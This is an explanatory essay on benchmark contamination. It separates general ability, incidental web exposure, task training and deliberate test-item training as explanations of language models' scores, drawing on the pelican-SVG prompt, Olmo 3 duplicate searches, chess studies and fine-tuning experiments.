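# Incidental exposure and deliberate test training as explanations of an AI model's success on a benchmark

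## What could explain a model's success on a familiar prompt?

Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers and developers use to score and compare AI models. A high score can come from ability that carries over to new questions, or from training on the test itself or on similar material. Outsiders have trouble telling these causes apart because most developers do not publish their training data.

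People may question a model's success on a familiar prompt even when the test is very informal. In October 2024 the software developer Simon Willison began asking language models for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. An SVG is a picture written as code, so a model that produces only text can draw one. Willison chose this request partly because he was "pretty sure" that no such files yet existed that could have ended up in training data (Willison, 2024, *Pelicans on a bicycle*). The prompt became famous, and almost every time he posted a drawing, readers would ask how he knew that the labs were not training for it. Willison (2025) replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that a lab that did so would get caught, because he would try other creatures on other vehicles and worse results there would make the training obvious. He added that even the best models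 still drew the pelican laughably badly.

That second point is now dated. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, published by September 2026, Willison (2026) found the pelicans from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra far better than those from the company's previous models. The readers' question of why a model draws the pelican well therefore matters more now than when they first asked it.

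### What a benchmark score measures

The share of a test's questions that a model gets right is used to estimate the share it would get right on new questions from the same source. With 500 questions and a true rate of 70%, the typical error due to chance is about two percentage points, and a longer test makes it smaller. But this reasoning holds only if the questions were not used in making the model. If the model trained on some of them, its success on those is poor evidence of how well it would answer others, and a longer test does not help if the model has seen the same share of its questions.

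An old remedy in machine learning is to divide the data. Benchmark makers publish a training split for practice and reserve a test split for scoring. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* summarizes the convention as "Anything goes on the training set," after which models compete on the test set.

Finding a benchmark's name in a model's training data does not show that the model trained on the test items. OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are public, trained on problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) could still use other GSM8K problems, which the developers had held out, as examples of text the model had not seen. Counts of contamination, the presence of test items in training data for whatever reason, therefore have to distinguish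 between a benchmark's splits. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) did so with reports from 23 contributors. Of 432 reports of benchmark data in a training corpus or model, 20 concerned training splits, 95 development splits (used for tuning a model before the final test) and 317 test splits.

Reserving a test split worked well while researchers chose their training data one dataset at a time. Language models learn from text collected across the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers, so a crawl can pick up a test split without anyone choosing it. Willison's prompt is a single public item with no reserved portion and no answer key. He judges the results by eye, and training on this test would mean training on drawings of pelicans on bicycles.

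### What one example does to a model

Developers train a language model in stages of very unequal size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining for Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), largely from crawled sources. Midtraining, a shorter continuation on more carefully chosen material, added 100 billion. Post-training followed, starting with supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows the Olmo 3 recipe, gives the size of that first step as 2.1 million examples. Even at a thousand tokens each, they would total about 2 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the pretraining text.

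During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every point in a document. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more probable. Training on a web page that contains a test question and its answer therefore makes the model more likely to produce the wording of the question as well as the answer, though the page is only one of an enormous number in the training data.

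Supervised fine-tuning applies the same calculation to a prompt paired with a chosen response. The prompt is already in the form that a user or a test will later use, and developers usually include only the response's tokens in the calculation. A test item in this data therefore trains the model directly to give that answer to that question. Olmo 3's recipe then adds preference training on 150,000 pairs of responses, which teaches the model to favour the better response in each pair.

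In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each one, for instance against the reference answer, and the update makes the answers that scored well more probable. Training on a test item this way never shows the model the solution, but the solution still influences training through the scores, because only attempts that reach the correct answer are reinforced. If every attempt fails, the update has no correct attempt to reinforce.

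In each stage the lesson spreads beyond the example. Research on "learning dynamics" studies how far. Suppose a developer trains a model for one small step on prompt *x* with answer *y*. For the model's predictions on some other prompt *x′*, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives this approximation:

Δ log π(*y* | *x′*) ≈ −η · A(*x′*) · K(*x′*, *x*) · G(*x*, *y*)

The left side is the change in the log-probabilities that the model gives to possible answers at *x′*. On the right, η is the step size, and G is the strength and direction of the correction from the training example. K measures how similar the model treats the two prompts as being, in that a weight change that alters its output on one also alters its output on the other. A converts the result into probabilities at *x′*. The formula applies directly to the first token of an answer and is more complicated for longer answers.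 *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the analysis to supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, reports that K stays fairly stable during training.

Training on the test item itself is the case where *x′* equals *x*. Close variants of the item normally have somewhat less influence, and less similar examples have less still, with no sharp cutoff. The formula also has no term for where an example came from or why someone included it. A question that arrived in a web crawl changes the weights in the same way as the same question typed in by an engineer, provided that the format and the moment in training are the same.

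### Four explanations

A developer hopes the explanation is general ability, meaning that the model's skills would work just as well on questions unlike any in the test. For example, a model that can write SVG code and has learned what pelicans and bicycles look like might draw a pelican on a bicycle even if its training data contained no such drawing.

The other explanations all involve training material related to this specific test. They differ in what the model saw and how that material got into the training data.

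| What the model saw | Collected broadly | Selected by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Incidental exposure | Task training |
| Test items, exact or reworded | Incidental exposure | Test-item training |

Incidental exposure can involve both similar examples and answers to the exact prompt, since a broad crawl collects both. For the pelican prompt, the similar examples would be SVG bicycle icons and bird drawings that people have put online. The answers to the exact prompt would include the pelicans that Willison has been publishing since 2024.

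Task training means choosing data to improve the kind of task a test asks for, without using the test's own items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it is "not a malpractice". Their examples include putting question-and-answer templates into pretraining data, and trying several pretraining mixtures and choosing the one that does best on benchmarks. A lab that trained its model on SVG drawing in general would also be doing task training. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, found little evidence of training on the exact pelican prompt, but concedes that such a lab would look identical to one whose model is simply good.

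In test-item training, the developer selects training data that contains the test items themselves, exact or reworded. This may be a mistake, because someone can pick a dataset for its quality without noticing that it includes test items.

The table's rows are not sharply separated. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, search for "semantic duplicates", training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach what is needed to solve it. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo 3's training data contain another function that does the same job by a different method. By their definition, that function is a duplicate. But flattening a list is also a standard programming exercise, which many programmers have done without having heard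 of MBPP, so the match alone is not evidence that anyone copied the benchmark.

The columns also don't correspond to pretraining and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into midtraining, and test questions can enter fine-tuning by accident. About 302,000 of the fine-tuning examples in the Olmo 3 recipe come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, and users can paste test questions into such conversations. The explanations can also all be true of one model, each accounting for some of its correct answers.

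### Presence, effect and intent

Someone who says that a lab "trained on the test" usually means three things: that the test material was in the data, that it raised the score, and that somebody intended it to. The word "contamination" does not help to separate these claims. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, define it as an "inadvertent" mixing of test samples into pretraining data, which excludes intent by definition. They do distinguish presence from effect, asking whether a single verbatim copy among 1.4 trillion tokens really gives a model an unfair advantage.

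Where the training data are open, a search can establish whether they contain a test item. The effect of that exposure is the difference between the model's result and the one it would have produced without it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, apply this comparison to each item and treat a score as part true performance and part contamination. Let *y* be 1 if the model gets an item right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let *y\** be the result the same model would have produced without the exposure. The inflation of the score is the average of *y* − *y\** over the whole test. A seen item that the model would have answered correctly anyway adds nothing to the inflation. Neither does an item that left a trace in the model without improving its answer, a possibility that Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, demonstrated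 on the much smaller models of the time.

Suppose three imaginary developers each have a model that would score 70 on a 100-question test without seeing the questions or training for the test. Developer A's web crawl happens to include a forum page with 20 of the questions and their answers. The model would have got 14 of those right and now gets 18, so it scores 74. Developer B tells its staff to slip 20 test questions into the fine-tuning data, but they pick easy ones that the model already answered correctly, and the score stays at 70. Developer C commissions 10,000 new questions in the style of the test, trains on them openly and scores 78. A and B both trained on test questions, but only B did so deliberately, and only A's score rose. C deliberately raised its score, and by more than A, without training on any test questions.

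In real cases too, whether the training data contained relevant material is a separate question from whether the developers intended to train for the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in a reinforcement-learning dataset for Olmo 3. The test items were certainly in the dataset, and the developers had selected the data, so the case counts as test-item training. But Spiesberger and colleagues describe it as an error, which the Olmo team has since fixed. For the pelican prompt, the public has a statement about intent, a denial by OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin that Willison quotes: "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing means adjusting a model again and again to raise a score. The denial can be entirely true even if OpenAI's web data contain hundreds of pelicans on bicycles.

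A reader who wants to know how a model will do on new questions needs to know how much exposure to the test changed its score, whatever the developer intended. Developer A's customers will expect 74 correct answers in a hundred and get about 70, even though A's exposure was accidental. Inflated scores also mislead researchers who compare methods, and Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warned in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that this leads them to publish wrong conclusions and discard correct ones. C's 78 may well hold up on new questions in the style of the test, but how far the gain extends beyond them is an open question.

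B's score is accurate, but its customers have lost a reason to believe the company's other figures, most of which they cannot check. An honest mistake also makes people trust a developer somewhat less, but they doubt its care rather than its honesty. The Olmo team had published the data, so outsiders could find the error.

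## Can many similar examples in web data explain the success by themselves?

The web contains millions of multiplication problems, chess games and short Python functions. A model trained on them may do well on a test of multiplication, chess or Python even if its training data included none of the test items.

A model asked "What is 24 times 18?" may have seen this problem, or a very similar one, and recall the answer. It may have learned how to multiply from many worked examples. Or it may have learned only the format, such as a bare number following a line that begins with "A:". Learning the format does not improve the model's arithmetic, but it raises the score of a model that could already multiply and had been answering in a form the scoring program did not accept.

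Unusual prompts help distinguish recall, learned skill and familiarity with the format. A model that relies on recall should do worse on 23 times 18 than on 24 times 18 if people write about 23 less often than about 24, and it may give the well-known answer to a slightly altered version of a well-known question. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with any two-digit number, and should fail only when the procedure changes, say to multiplication in base nine. Familiarity with the format should help equally with common and rare numbers, and the benefit should vanish when the question's layout changes.

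Willison's check with other creatures and vehicles would therefore detect a model that relies on recall, but not one that has learned from thousands of web icons how to draw any animal riding any vehicle in SVG.

### Common and rare content

The early evidence pointed towards recall. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often whole numbers occur in the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, and then gave arithmetic problems to three models trained on it. The largest, GPT-J, got 36% of multiplications right when the prompt included two worked examples. But its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth. On addition problems, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the "rare" numbers occurred in the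 Pile on the order of millions of times.

Some of that gap may reflect difficulty, since round numbers such as 10 and 50 are both common and easy to multiply by, and a correlational study cannot fully separate the two. But difficulty is a poor explanation for the gap between neighbours like 23 and 24, where GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 points. The gap nearly disappeared when the task was converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. GPT-J was almost perfect at this with eight examples in the prompt. So its accuracy depended heavily on frequency only when the procedure was hard for it.

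*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that frequency in web text would affect language models' accuracy even on tasks where it logically should not, because the models learn by predicting that text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found this effect in o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before it answers. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for any message, but o1's accuracy was 92% when the hidden message was a very probable string of words and 47% when it was very improbable.

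Results from 2026 are more moderate. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested 27 model configurations on Dutch word puzzles. Of the features reported, the frequency of the answer was the best predictor of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.45. That accounts for about a fifth of the variation between puzzles, and people also find rare words harder. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) replaced common words with rare ones in tests of grammar. When the researchers asked six models yes/no questions, average accuracy on sentences about verbs that can drop their object fell from 87.0% with the most common words to 72.6% with the rarest. On one kind of subject-verb agreement, accuracy stayed at about 96%. A different way of scoring the same models reversed the pattern, with a drop of 1.6 points for the first kind of sentence and 3.7 for the second. The effect of rarity on accuracy therefore depends on the task and the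 scoring method.

### Learning a procedure

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. They estimated each document's influence on an answer, meaning how much the probability of that answer would change if the document had not been in the training data. Retraining the model without each document would take too much computation, so they used a mathematical approximation.

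The study ranked documents by their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 problems in simple arithmetic, slopes of lines and linear equations. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answers to the mathematical problems almost never appeared there, even when they were somewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others, and the top-ranked documents often contained a formula or code for computing a slope.

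We would expect this if the models had learned to compute slopes from many demonstrations. It does not contradict the earlier work on number frequency, because Ruis and colleagues chose kinds of problem that the models solved at least 80% of the time, and GPT-J was far below that level in multiplication. A model can also learn a procedure but carry it out less reliably on unfamiliar material, as the cipher results suggest.

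Procedures can transfer between subjects. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that short initial training on abstract, structured data helped models learn better later from language, code and mathematics. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so recall cannot explain the benefit.

If similar examples help a model by teaching it a procedure, they don't compete with general ability as an explanation, because models acquire every ability by training on examples. The dispute is then about how much a problem can differ from those examples before the procedure stops working.

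### Chess with and without familiar positions

Chess is a good test case because nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has recorded. In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model for continuing text, and users soon found that it played chess well. *Debunking the Chessboard* estimates its Elo rating at about 1750, the level of a good club player, based on hundreds of games.

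OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) states that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, the standard notation for recording moves, all between players rated 1800 or higher. This is at best indirect evidence about GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The rating limit shows that someone selected the games, so GPT-4's chess data were not simply a by-product of crawling the web.

Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct by giving it the moves so far in PGN and having it continue the text. Recall of whole games could not explain the results, because the model still played remarkably well in a few dozen games that reached positions never seen online, and it made no illegal move in at least a few thousand moves. But its play depended on the earlier moves as well as the current position. Carlini took chess puzzles and found legal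 but absurd sequences of moves that led to exactly the same positions. Given these histories, the model solved only half as many puzzles. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred that weak players were playing and continued in kind, or that it may have lost track of the board. On either explanation, its skill depended on the game resembling those that people post online.

The format of the prompt also mattered, since having many similar examples in the training data was evidently not enough if the prompt did not resemble them. GPT-4, with all those games in its training data, could not finish a game against Carlini without a few illegal moves. The blogger Dynomight, whose explanation Willison passed on in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (2024), attributes such failures mainly to the chat format, arguing that a model naturally produces good moves when it continues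 a game record but plays much worse when the task is recast as a conversation.

Enough similar examples in the right form can produce most of a benchmark score, even in a model with no other ability. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a tiny model with 25 million weights only on 13.3 million positions from chess puzzles, each paired with the best move. On new puzzles that called for checkmate in one to three moves, it found a correct move in 81.7% of positions. ChessGPT, a model more than a hundred times larger that had trained on a broad range of chess material from the web, did so in 27.9%. When Tang instead trained the tiny model on 54,681 positions from games between computer programs, it found 2.2% of the correct moves, and most of the moves it produced were illegal. This version had about 240 times fewer positions to learn from, so the kind of position may not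 be the only reason it did worse.

Scores like that are weak evidence of how a model handles positions unlike the examples. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, gave general-purpose models three sets of 500 positions. Positions in the first set had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the second set by playing ten random moves for each side, and the third by scattering pieces over the board. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of positions in the first set, 8.2% in the second and 51.6% in the third. Scattered positions may well be harder to play, but the rules for legal moves are the same in all three sets, so the rise in illegal moves is better evidence of reliance on similar examples than the fall in move quality is.

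Reasoning narrowed the absolute difference between scattered and familiar positions but did not eliminate it. When Pleiss and colleagues let GPT-5 reason at moderate length, its average loss per move fell by 72%. It still lost the equivalent of about three pawns per move in scattered positions, compared with about a tenth of a pawn in familiar ones. All the models in this study date from February 2026 or earlier, and the comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning settings, so the figures don't measure what today's best models can do.

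### Searching Olmo 3 for duplicates that share no wording

Researchers in the chess studies had to infer what the models had trained on, but Spiesberger and colleagues could check directly because Olmo 3's training data are public. They searched 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total.

The researchers first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. For each benchmark item, they ranked the training examples by this similarity and kept the top 0.1%. Because similar texts can contain different problems, they then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check up to 100 candidates per item in each of five training datasets. A pair was accepted if the training example posed the same task, posed a harder one that included it, or supplied the idea needed for the test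 problem. They rechecked the accepted pairs with a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a set of programming competition problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some real duplicates. In their check on CodeForces, the judge missed 30% of one type.

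Wrongly accepted pairs deserve more attention than they get. In the check on MBPP, the first judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, an item with 100 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 99% chance of getting at least one false one. The second judge will have removed some of these. The main support for the MBPP result is that the closest match was a duplicate for 90% of items, and that the judge accepted 40% of the candidates sampled from the top 0.1%, far more than errors could produce. For CodeForces, the first judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the check, but the closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of problems, and the 76% figure depends on candidates much further down the list.

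The answer also depends on what counts as a duplicate. When Spiesberger and colleagues sorted a sample of the accepted pairs, 63% for CodeForces and 43% for MBPP were different problems that the same algorithm solves. For example, one MBPP item asks for the greatest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any stretch of a binary string, and its duplicate asks for the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Programmers solve both with the same textbook method. Training on the second problem may well help with the first, but few people would call it contamination if a student practiced this way.

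Developers' filters remove few such pairs. Developers usually remove training text that shares a run of words or characters with a test item; GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for 13 words in a row. Spiesberger and colleagues applied seven filters to the duplicates they had found, including reconstructions of those used for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3. No single filter removed more than 6.5%, and all seven together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The filters were at some disadvantage, because the Olmo team had already cleaned the data and presumably removed the easiest cases. Even so, a filter that compares wording cannot recognize a different problem with the same solution.

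Better search tools will close part of this gap. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches more than a trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and allows for substituted, added and missing words. The program found contamination that existing tools had missed. But it compares texts word by word and in order, so it is much better suited to finding paraphrases than problems that share only an algorithm.

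### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates affect a score by splitting each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, the seen items, and then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related benchmark as a control. They call a gain shallow generalization if it extends to the unseen half but not to the control.

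The version of MuSR the researchers used consists of 250 murder mysteries in which the model must pick the culprit from two suspects. Each story comes from a logical outline, so they could write a new story from the same outline or change branches that do not affect the solution. For MBPP, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write different Python solutions to the same tasks. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced categories such as colours with shapes. Their results follow in percent correct, with ranges covering several kinds of duplicate.

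| Benchmark (score before) | Training examples | Seen half | Unseen half | Control (score before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (66.0) | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 (28.3) |
| MuSR (66.0) | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 (28.3) |
| MBPP (46.4) | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 (55.3) |
| MBPP (46.4) | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 (55.3) |
| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 (50.1) |
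| ZebraLogic (36.9) | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 (50.1) |

On MuSR, the model gained about 20 points both on the stories it had trained on and on new ones, so it cannot have been recalling particular solutions. It had learned something that all the mysteries share, perhaps how to weigh means, motive and opportunity, or perhaps only what form an answer should take.

The results on MBPP were different. Exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 17 points and on the unseen half by only 2, which is within the margin of error, so the effect looks like recall. Semantic duplicates helped less on the seen half, but they also helped on the unseen half and on the control, HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python functions. The HumanEval score rose by about 12 points, more than the score on MBPP itself. This looks more like ordinary learning of Python, and it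 does not meet the researchers' own definition of shallow generalization.

Semantic duplicates did not help on ZebraLogic, and combining all three changes lowered the score by almost 9 points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the puzzles had become too different from the originals. Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of the benchmark, which makes the results harder to interpret.

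The case for shallow generalization therefore rests mainly on MuSR, whose control is weak. That control, True Detective, contains much harder mysteries, and Olmo 3 scored 28% on it when random guessing would give about 24%. A model that had become somewhat better at solving mysteries might still have scored close to chance. ZebraLogic's control is no better suited, since it consists of school science questions. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat scores only weak evidence that the gains do not transfer.

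A further complication is that Olmo 3 trained on step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which itself solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When the researchers instead used a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%, Olmo 3 reached about 82% rather than about 86%. In both cases it scored a little below its teacher, as it might if it was learning the teacher's way of reasoning about such stories. Web pages that happen to resemble a test item rarely include a solution by one of the best models of the day. The size of these gains is therefore a better guide to the effect of commissioned training data than to the effect of a web crawl.

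Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether any text on a similar subject would have the same effect. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the training examples with the most similar embeddings that were not duplicates. The MBPP score rose by 2 points, again within the margin of error, and the ZebraLogic score fell from 36.9% to 22.9%, perhaps because most of the similar puzzles were far too easy. The MuSR score barely changed, but that is weak evidence because even the closest examples in Olmo 3's data were unlike these mysteries. A more informative control would use new mysteries from the same generator, with Claude's solutions, that duplicate no test item. If they also raised the score by 20 points, the gain would not depend on duplication.

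### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Training only on duplicates exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a diluted mixture. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test item. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 seen items. They trained three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, for ten passes over this mixture.

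The models trained on duplicates scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than those trained on ordinary data alone, even though the added data contained no version of these mysteries. The scores were 62.4% against 51.0% for Olmo 3, 68.9% against 59.0% for Qwen3, and 74.7% against 63.3% for Qwen3.5.

The Olmo 3 result is the least reliable. There was no difference halfway through training, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on ordinary data got worse. The two Qwen models showed a clear gain after five passes, so the effect is probably real.

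It is more doubtful that the rate is realistic. It comes from MBPP, whose items are exercises that programmers have written out many times. The search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of MuSR items, so the actual rate for MuSR may be close to zero. The MBPP estimate also looks high. Spiesberger and colleagues say they considered roughly 350 million texts for each test item. Four in 10,000 of those would be 140,000 duplicates, yet elsewhere they put the number for an MBPP item at between tens and a hundred. The figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the pairs that the judge examined, but then most of the 140,000 are an extrapolation. The researchers also duplicated all 125 seen items at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data, a large share for a single type of puzzle.

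### How much of a success similar examples can carry

Similar examples can explain nearly all of a model's success in a narrow domain if there are enough of them in the right format, as the tiny chess model shows. For general-purpose models, the best measurements are gains of 10 to 20 points on unseen questions, and those come from fine-tuning models that are small by current standards on selected examples.

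Larger models may learn more from the same web data. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that in small models, two texts push the weights in similar directions mainly when they share words. In more capable models, texts with the same meaning also do so, even a text and its translation. In the earlier formula, K between a test item and its semantic duplicates grows as models improve. This could help explain why a newer model does much better than its predecessor on a familiar prompt when the amount of similar material on the web has hardly changed. But the examples alone would not explain that improvement, because it would depend on the newer model's greater ability to learn from them.

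Having many similar examples in the training data does not guarantee success. Olmo 3's training data contain a semantic duplicate of every item in MBPP, yet the model solved fewer than half of the items before the extra fine-tuning. No experiment has yet shown how many items it solved because of the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues did no fine-tuning for CodeForces, and they found that the problems with duplicates tend to be easier, so a model would be more likely to solve them anyway.

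## Is it cheating to train a model on the kind of question a test asks?

A developer can collect or write training examples that resemble a test's questions instead of relying on the web for them, or it can adjust the rest of its training data until the score goes up. Both are forms of task training. People disagree about whether task training is fair, because it can raise a model's score more than it improves the model's performance on the work people want it to do.

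### Between accident and cheating

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected several such practices from technical reports that developers published from late 2023 onwards. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data (requests paired with good answers) in pretraining. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining text to look more like question answering.

Many popular fine-tuning datasets contain the training splits of benchmarks, or questions derived from them. Training on these questions is the most clearly permitted kind of task training. It is also among the closest to the test, since the practice questions usually come from the same source as the scored ones. Developers can also have a language model write more practice questions. MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, two collections of synthetic mathematics problems, together contain about 600,000 examples.

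The least direct practice is to choose a data mixture by its benchmark results, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3. The benchmarks then influence the training even if no document in the chosen mixture resembles a test question, because developers choose a mixture that suits the benchmarks' kind of question over one that is better for something the benchmarks leave out.

Most of these practices have an obvious purpose besides raising the score. People ask chatbots questions, so practice at answering questions makes a model more useful, and a developer may want both the usefulness and the score. Hugging Face did not try to sort out such cases when it replaced its leaderboard for open models in 2024. It complained that some models had possibly trained "on benchmark data or on data very similar to benchmark data", which covers both test-item training and task training.

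Researchers had less reason to worry about task training when everyone used the same training data. According to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), the designer of an evaluation used to specify both the training and the test data. Researchers who competed on ImageNet, the leading image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, trained their models on its labelled pictures. This was task training, but every competitor had the same pictures. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so two models evaluated on the same test can have had very different training.

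### Newer models and their lead

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much unequal preparation matters. They tested 56 base models (pretrained but not post-trained), with 70 million to 70 billion weights, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark. They compared models trained before November 2023 with those trained after it, because reports of task training during pretraining began to appear around then.

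Newer models could be better simply because their developers spent more computing power on them. To allow for this, the researchers fitted the following equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is the model's accuracy. C is the number of arithmetic operations in its pretraining, estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Small models often do no better than guessing, and c_e is the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise. α is the gain in accuracy for each unit of log C above c_e. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, r is the accuracy of random guessing (a quarter when there are four options), and ε is the error, which is the part of A that the other terms don't explain. If a newer and an older model used the same amount of computation, everything except θ and the error cancels when their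 accuracies are compared, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal computation.

That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training splits of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K the 600,000 synthetic mathematics examples. Afterwards the newer and older models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, too little to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained much more from the practice, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had plenty of it.

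Strong models stayed ahead of weak ones after the extra fine-tuning, and only the lead associated with a model's date disappeared. If fine-tuning had simply made all the models alike, pretraining computation should have become a worse predictor of their scores. Instead, it became a better one. On MMLU, the equation explained 94% of the variation in scores before the extra fine-tuning and 99% after it.

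The researchers also checked whether their settings had favoured the older models. They let each newer model use whichever of five learning rates (the size of the training steps) gave it the best MMLU score, while the older models kept their original settings. The newer models still led by only half a point.

In another experiment, they deliberately produced the same kind of gap using only older models. They fine-tuned copies of these models on the practice data, which put the copies 9 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. When they then trained both groups on the practice data, that lead vanished too. This is good evidence that task training can create a gap of the size they had observed, but less direct evidence that it caused the observed gap, because the researchers could not inspect most of the newer models' data. They had to assume that a late round of fine-tuning has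 much the same effect as task data mixed into pretraining, and that they had fine-tuned the models enough for further practice to make no difference.

If the newer models led on GSM8K because they had practised more, they may well have had more of the skill it is meant to measure, just as a person who works through hundreds of thousands of arithmetic problems gets better at them. Fine-tuning the models equally shows where the lead came from, but not how far the skill extends.

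### Memorised answers or a familiar format

The newer models might also have led because their training data included the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by changing the format of the questions. Two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense), also offer four possible answers to each question, but they usually use cloze scoring, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. MMLU instead lists the options in the prompt, and the model picks one.

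With cloze scoring, newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag. The researchers then put the same questions into MMLU's format, and the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from its usual format to cloze scoring cut the newer models' lead from about 7 points to less than one.

A model that had memorised the answer to a question should benefit in both formats, since the right answer is the same. It might benefit in only one if it had memorised the question together with its list of options. But that would not explain why the older models caught up on ARC and HellaSwag after training on the MMLU data, which consisted of training splits. Training on other questions cannot give a model memorised answers to these, but it can teach the model to read a list of options and choose from it, which the newer models had probably learned already.

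The researchers conclude that newer models did better on MMLU largely because they were better at multiple-choice questions, and did not necessarily "know more". This conclusion applies only when models are compared at equal computation, so a newer model with much more pretraining could still know a great deal more than an older one. The format experiments don't cover GSM8K, whose answers are numbers the model has to work out, so they cannot rule out memorised items there.

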